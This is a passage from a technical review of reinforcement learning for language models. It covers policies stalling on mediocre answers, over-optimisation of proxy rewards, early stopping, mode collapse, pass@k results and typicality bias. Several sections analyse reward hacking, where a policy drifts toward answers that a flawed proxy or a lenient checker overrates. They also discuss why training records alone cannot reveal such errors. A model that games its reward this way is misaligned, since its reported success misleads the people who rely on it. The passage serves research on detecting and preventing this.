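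| Entropy (variety of outputs) | Often falls | Low, unless many wordings earn the same score | Low, unless many wordings earn the same score | Low, unless many wordings earn the same score |
| Probability of known best answers | Falls | Drops early, then recovers very slowly | Drops early, then recovers very slowly | High for at least some of them |
| After brief supervised training on known best answers | Drifts back to the overrated answers | Keeps the best answers, and both rewards rise | Keeps the best answers, and both rewards rise | Little change |

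Variance and entropy alone are weak evidence of stalling, because variance can also fall during over-optimisation once the proxy nears its maximum. In the two original runs that rewarded citing too many features, 68 and 51 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal.

The test in the last row is more informative. Suppose the policy has settled on one answer, and supervised training then raises the best answer's probability to 15%. If the settled answer has a proxy score of 0.8 and the best has 1, further reinforcement learning makes the best answer the more likely one after about 22 units of time, compared with about 25,000 from a starting probability of 0.0001. If the settled answer is instead a bad one with a proxy score of 1.2, the best answer's probability falls from 15% to 7.5% in about 21 units.

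This test can't distinguish the two kinds of stall, because the proxy ranks the best answer first in both. Telling them apart requires people or a stricter checker to judge the answers the policy has settled on. Correcting the score would then be enough to move the policy off a bad answer. A mediocre answer is already scored correctly, so moving the policy off it requires underrating that answer, making better ones more likely or changing the update rule.

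### Why a flat curve is ambiguous

A reward plateau isn't enough to identify a stall, because the best attainable reward is usually unknown. Sampling from the initial policy can show that a better answer exists, but can't easily rule one out. If the best answer has a probability of 5%, 60 samples have a 95% chance of including it, but if its probability is 0.01%, the same chance requires about 30,000 samples.

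A higher score from a learned reward model may be an error. In Gao and colleagues' noise model, if half of the proxy's variance is noise, an answer that scores one point above average is, on average, only half a point above average in true quality. Picking the top scorer from hundreds of samples would therefore find an answer that seems better even if the policy had already reached the best one. People should read some of these answers before diagnosing a stall.

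Over-optimisation is a little harder to detect from the training record than a stall. Moya and colleagues prove that we can't tell from the complete training record, including every answer, score and gradient, whether a checker accepts wrong answers. The record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct, because correctness affects training only through the checker. We can sometimes detect a stall because an answer with a higher proxy score can appear in the record, but we still can't tell from the record whether the answer the policy has settled on is mediocre or worthless.

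Auditing a share of the answers provides the missing information. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from the errors. Accuracy rose to 95.2%.

### Early stopping

Early stopping works against over-optimisation because an earlier version of the policy is better than the final one. In the example curve, stopping at a KL divergence of 9 instead of 25 gives a gain of 1.35 rather than 0.98. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

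It is hard to know when to stop training without access to the ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the list of criteria in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely those answers are without the list. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak checker, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when to stop.

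Early stopping can't improve a stalled policy. With correct rewards and exact gradients, the expected reward never falls during training, so no earlier version was better. In the running example, the policy averages just under 0.8 whether training stops at time 100 or time 30,000. Stopping when the reward curve flattens does save computation, which the designer could use to try a different reward or starting policy.

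If the policy has stalled on a bad answer with a middling score, the untrained policy may be the best version available. In that case, early stopping prevents a small loss but can't yield a better policy than the untrained one.

### Can a stall protect against reward hacking?

A policy that has stalled on a mediocre answer should also be slow to find a rare answer that the proxy overrates. This is an inference from the logit rule, and no published experiment seems to have tested it directly. Suppose the mediocre answer scores 0.8 and a bad answer with probability 0.0001 scores 1.2. By the two-output formula, the bad answer needs about 12,500 units of time to take over.

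Stalling protects against the bad answer only temporarily, and it also holds back the best answer. When the policy almost always gives the mediocre answer, the bad answer has an advantage of 0.4 and the best one 0.2, so the best answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one only if it is already more than twice as likely. If both have a probability of 0.0001, the policy will leave the mediocre answer for the bad one.

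Any policy that gives nearly all its probability to one answer is slow to find a rare one, whether or not the answer it favours is mediocre. If the policy had settled on the best answer, the bad one would lead by only 0.2 and would need about 25,000 units from the same starting probability. Escaping the stall towards the best answer therefore protects the policy better than staying in it.

Moya and colleagues come closest to a test, in simulations where the checker gives correct answers and accepted errors the same reward. When errors made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, accuracy improved for as long as they tracked it. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. A low starting share of errors therefore delayed or prevented hacking, but the simulations had no mediocre answer for the policy to stall on. The 30% case is also a reason for caution about a simpler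 model with one correct answer, one accepted error and separate logits. In that model, whichever answer started out more likely would have stayed ahead, but the policy in the simulations shared parameters across answers, and the errors gained ground.

In language models, rarity is probably an even weaker safeguard, because a rare answer can come from a fairly common tendency, as the runs by Egashira and colleagues suggested. Training can also make an output far more likely. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical output of the trained policy is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the initial policy.

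## How stalling relates to mode collapse in language models

A trained language model tends to give similar answers when asked the same open question many times. Stalling differs from mode collapse in that the answers the model stops giving are better than the ones it keeps, rather than equally good. Most measurements of lost variety can't distinguish the two on their own, because they record only how similar the answers are or how many problems the model can still solve, not what reward the missing answers would have received.

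### Similar answers to open questions

Kirk, Mediratta and others found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024) that RLHF makes a model's outputs less diverse than supervised fine-tuning does. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists low entropy as a known trait of models trained on feedback, with probability skewed towards the more likely answers.

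The largest study of finished models is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. To measure how similar the responses were, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. Two responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this scale. Responses from the same model to the same request averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

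Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity between answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

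The critique also includes new responses from 15 models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so these newer models were about as repetitive as the older ones. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of their responses mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would make the comparison if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

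Both studies measured finished models, so they can't show whether pretraining, imitation of good answers or reinforcement learning made the responses so similar.

### One attempt compared with many

Studies of reasoning models do compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. They often use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt contributes

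1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average chance of solving a problem is 45% for the trained model and 6% for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 99.7% for the base model, but it cannot exceed 50% for the trained model. The base model's average becomes higher than the trained model's at 14 attempts.

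In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when both were given tens or hundreds. They found this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, comparing them to versions trained on a reward for correct final answers. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

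With so many attempts, a model might guess a correct number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models still solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lower entropy explains only part of the gap, because the trained model still fell behind when they raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's.

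Their conclusion that the training makes a model find known solutions more reliably without giving it new ones is too strong as a general rule. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier, a model failed every HAS puzzle in 128 attempts at each, but solved nearly all the test puzzles after training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also takes the opposite position in its title.

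The number of answers sampled per prompt, called the group size, also matters. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with different group sizes. The table gives averages, in per cent, over six mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of other skills.

| Model | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@256 | Other skills, pass@1 | Other skills, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
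| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 18.7 | 59.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 17.7 | 55.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 17.7 | 61.7 |

Training with groups of 2 improved both measures in mathematics, so a loss at large k isn't inevitable. The loss was largest with groups of 8, a common choice. On the other skills, every trained version did worse than the base model at 256 attempts.

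### Can a right-or-wrong reward create a mediocre output?

By Shang and colleagues' definition, a mediocre output must score above the initial average and below the best output. If the only scores are 0 and 1, no answer to a single problem can meet that definition. Following the exact gradient for that problem also can't lower the model's success rate on it, because the success rate is the expected reward. So if the base model solves a problem 2% of the time and the trained model never does, neither mediocre outputs nor the problem's exact gradient can explain the drop. Updates on other problems may have changed parameters that this one depends on, or the sampled updates may have differed from the exact gradient.

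Rewards do little to counter mode collapse on problems that the model rarely solves. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer and provide no learning signal for GRPO. Problems in a held-out benchmark never produce a reward during training, so no reward counters the collapse on them.

A maze experiment supports the idea that pass@k can fall without any loss of alternative solutions. Plyusov and colleagues accepted only one sequence of moves per maze, the shortest path. GRPO still reduced pass@k early in training. By the end, the trained models solved 66% to 76% of mazes on the first attempt, depending on the group size, and only 67% to 77% within 256 attempts. This means that each model solved a given maze either nearly every time or almost never.

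Attraction to mediocre outputs can still occur with habits that a model applies to many problems, even when each answer scores 0 or 1. Suppose a model uses a method that solves 60% of all problems half the time, and a method that solves 80% of them 5% of the time. Otherwise, it uses one of many methods that solve nothing. The common method is mediocre because its average reward of 0.6 is above the overall average of 0.34 but below the better method's 0.8. If each method has its own logit, the common method's logit rises at a rate of 0.13 and the better method's at only 0.023, so the better method loses probability at a rate of about 0.002.

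Pass@k can't detect stalling because it doesn't show which method produced an answer or how well that method works on other problems. A drop in pass@k could also mean that the model has settled on its best method and abandoned a worse one that happened to solve different problems. To distinguish these cases, researchers could sort the base model's solutions by method, measure how often each method succeeds, and check whether training suppressed a more successful method than the one the model settled on.

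### When several answers earn the same reward

If several answers are correct, any way of dividing the probability among them earns the maximum reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy.

The outcome then depends on the path training takes, and the logit rule favours the answer that is already more likely. Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 10%, and many wrong answers share the remaining 60%. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, but each logit rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.18 for one and 0.06 for the other. When the policy reaches 90% accuracy, the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 3 to 1 to about 36 to 1, and the rarer one has dropped to 2.4%. If a single wrong answer held the whole 60% instead, the ratio would reach only about 8 to 1, because training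 would push that answer's logit down and the correct ones would not have to rise as far.

This is mode collapse without any attraction to a mediocre output, since the policy gives up no reward. But as in a stall, it happens because the push on each output is scaled by that output's current probability. It also happens with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't necessary. Noise determines which answer the policy collapses onto mainly when the correct answers start out about equally likely. The exact gradient would keep them level, but with sampling, later updates enlarge the lead of whichever one turns up more often in the first few batches.

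A KL penalty picks out one of the many optimal policies. As the penalty gets weaker, its optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the base model restricted to correct answers. If the base model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, the filtered model gives them with 20%, 44% and 36%. To reach a success rate μ from a base rate A, the penalty strength β must satisfy

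1/β = ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A) / A)

For a base model that is right 10% of the time, a penalty weight of β = 0.23 gives 90% accuracy at the optimum, and β = 0.15 gives 99%. A much weaker penalty can therefore add hardly any accuracy, and it does less to keep the policy close to the base model during training.

Dymetman argues that real training may miss this optimum because the model can't represent it. His example has 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the one before, so it can't relate the third token to the first. It can still produce a correct sequence by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, three such sequences made up 97% of its outputs, and at β = 0.1, just one of them did. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six correct sequences that the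 policy had almost stopped producing.

Limited flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed when it was trained from the base model with a weak penalty. Starting instead from a policy trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse, so the order of training mattered, as the logit rule would suggest. As GX-Chen and colleagues argue, large language models may be flexible enough to avoid the toy policy's limits.

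### Locking onto one path

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes a similar feedback loop in diffusion language models. These models start with fully masked text and fill it in over several steps, in an order that can vary, so many paths can lead to the same answer. The reward depends only on that answer. A path sampled slightly more often early in training receives more positive updates, which make it still more likely. The paper calls this *trajectory locking* and proves that the variety of paths sets an upper limit on the variety of answers.

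Their remedy trains the model towards a fixed target, in which equally rewarded paths keep the relative probabilities they had in a reference model. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-5.4 compare sets of 16 responses from the trained and base models, counting only correct solutions and judging variety by method rather than wording. On the MATH-500 problems, GPT-5.4 rated their model more varied than the base model in 12.4% of comparisons and less varied in 5.1%, with the rest tied. On a programming benchmark, the figures were 31.2% and 19.3%.

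This shows that the remedy can increase variety, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training causes locking. On MATH-500, ESPO, an existing reward-maximising method, produced less varied correct solutions than the base model in 10.0% of comparisons and more varied ones in 7.5%. That difference is too small to establish a loss of variety. The judge also compared only the finished answers, not the paths that led to them.

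Trajectory locking, like the collapse among correct answers, is not attraction to a mediocre output if the lost paths lead to equally good answers. It could contribute to a stall if the favoured path led to a middling answer, but the experiments gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0, so no answer could earn a middling reward.

### Rare solutions that a batch misses

Plyusov and colleagues examine how small groups of samples affect rare correct answers. Only groups with both right and wrong answers produce an update. Let μ be the probability of any correct answer and τ the probability of the rare correct kind. The chance that a group of N produces an update but misses the rare kind is

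(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, this is 45% with groups of 2, 66% with groups of 8 and 19% with groups of 32. Groups of intermediate size carry the greatest risk because small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare kind. This matches the dip in the table above, although the formula doesn't predict its exact location.

When a group of samples doesn't include the rare kind of correct answer, the update raises the probability of the correct answers that were sampled, and the rare kind loses probability to them. In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size. But many individual correct answers became less likely than they had been at the start when groups were of intermediate size, while almost none did with groups of 131,072. Limited sampling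 therefore caused most of these losses in the simulation.

The language model runs show the same loss more directly. Plyusov and colleagues collected correct solutions that the base model would rarely write and measured how much training raised their negative log-likelihood. A larger increase means the solutions became less likely. The increase was 0.19 with groups of 2, 0.68 with groups of 8 and 0.52 with groups of 32.

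F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers in the group and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight keeps about 35% of its weight, and a group with one keeps about 94%. With groups of 8, this raised pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. But lowering the learning rate instead raised pass@256 to 69.2%, so most of the gain on that measure may come from smaller updates. F-GRPO had a clearer advantage on the other skills, where it reached 63.3% at 256 attempts, compared with 57.9% for the lower learning rate.

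The evidence on KL penalties conflicts. Plyusov and colleagues found that adding one to GRPO raised pass@256 in mathematics to 72.0%, whereas Yue and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.001 greatly reduced pass@128.

When a policy forgets a rare correct solution, the solutions that replace it earn the same reward, so this isn't attraction to a mediocre output. But if the reward also included intermediate scores, the policy could lose the best answer in the same way, by failing to sample it, and would then have trouble moving away from a mediocre one.

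### Raters who prefer the familiar

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and others attribute part of mode collapse to *typicality bias*, human raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. A reward model trained on these raters' choices would overrate the answers a language model already gives most often.

A simple version adds α ln π_ref(y) to the reward of each answer, where π_ref is the reference policy and α is the strength of the bias. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is then proportional to

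π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

If α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3, so two equally good answers whose probabilities start at a ratio of 2 to 1 end at 8 to 1. Because the reward is higher for the familiar answer, a better optimiser would produce the same collapse.

When one answer is better, the strength of the bias determines whether the problem is a stall or a ranking error. In the running example, the mediocre output starts out ten times as likely as the best one. A bias of α = 0.05 narrows the gap between their scores from 0.2 to 0.085. The best output still ranks first, but escaping a stall in which it has a probability of 0.0001 takes about 59,000 units of time instead of 25,000. Above α = 0.087, the mediocre output scores higher than the best one, so a policy that settles on it is doing what the proxy rewards, and the problem is a ranking error.

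Of the explanations for lost variety, a moderate typicality bias comes closest to attraction to a mediocre output. It gives extra reward to the familiar answers that the policy gradient already pushes hardest. If a familiar answer is poor, the extra reward can raise it to a middling score, which is the harmful error that Shang and colleagues identify. Measurements on a real reward model are still needed to find out whether the bias is weak enough that the better answer scores highest.

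### Could stalling explain bland prose?

To show that language models write blandly because training got stuck on safe, middling text, researchers would have to find better prose that the model could already write before reinforcement learning, and have readers confirm that it is better without knowing its source. They would also have to show that the reward model scores the better prose above the bland kind, and that the better prose became less likely during training while the bland kind took over and the reward levelled off.

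None of the studies of similarity or pass@k above provides this evidence. Jiang and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't follow the models through training, and the experiments on reasoning used rewards of 1 or 0. The constraint experiments by Shang and colleagues come closer, because full compliance earned the highest reward and three small models still converged on responses that earned half credit. But the reward in those experiments checked rules such as the first letter of each word, not the quality of the writing.

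The metaphors about time allow a rough check. Among the responses that committed to a single metaphor, about 15% used something other than a river. If those alternatives behaved like one output and the reward model scored them 0.2 higher than the river, they would overtake it in about 22 units of time under the two-output equation. A long stall requires the better answer to be rare, and these alternatives aren't rare in the pool as a whole. But some of the 15 models may hardly ever produce them, and those models could still stall.

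Changing the request also brings out less common ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test whether the new answers were better. Earlier studies, including *Verbalized Sampling*, also increased variety through prompting. These results show that a trained model can still produce some alternatives, but they don't show that its reward model preferred them.

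Bland prose may also score higher because people disagree about bolder prose. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each example and found that they often disagreed about which response was better. If half of the raters give a striking metaphor 1 and the other half give it 0.2, its average is 0.6, which is lower than that of a plain metaphor everyone rates 0.7. A reward model trained on these averages would rank the plain metaphor first, so training that settled on it would not have stalled.
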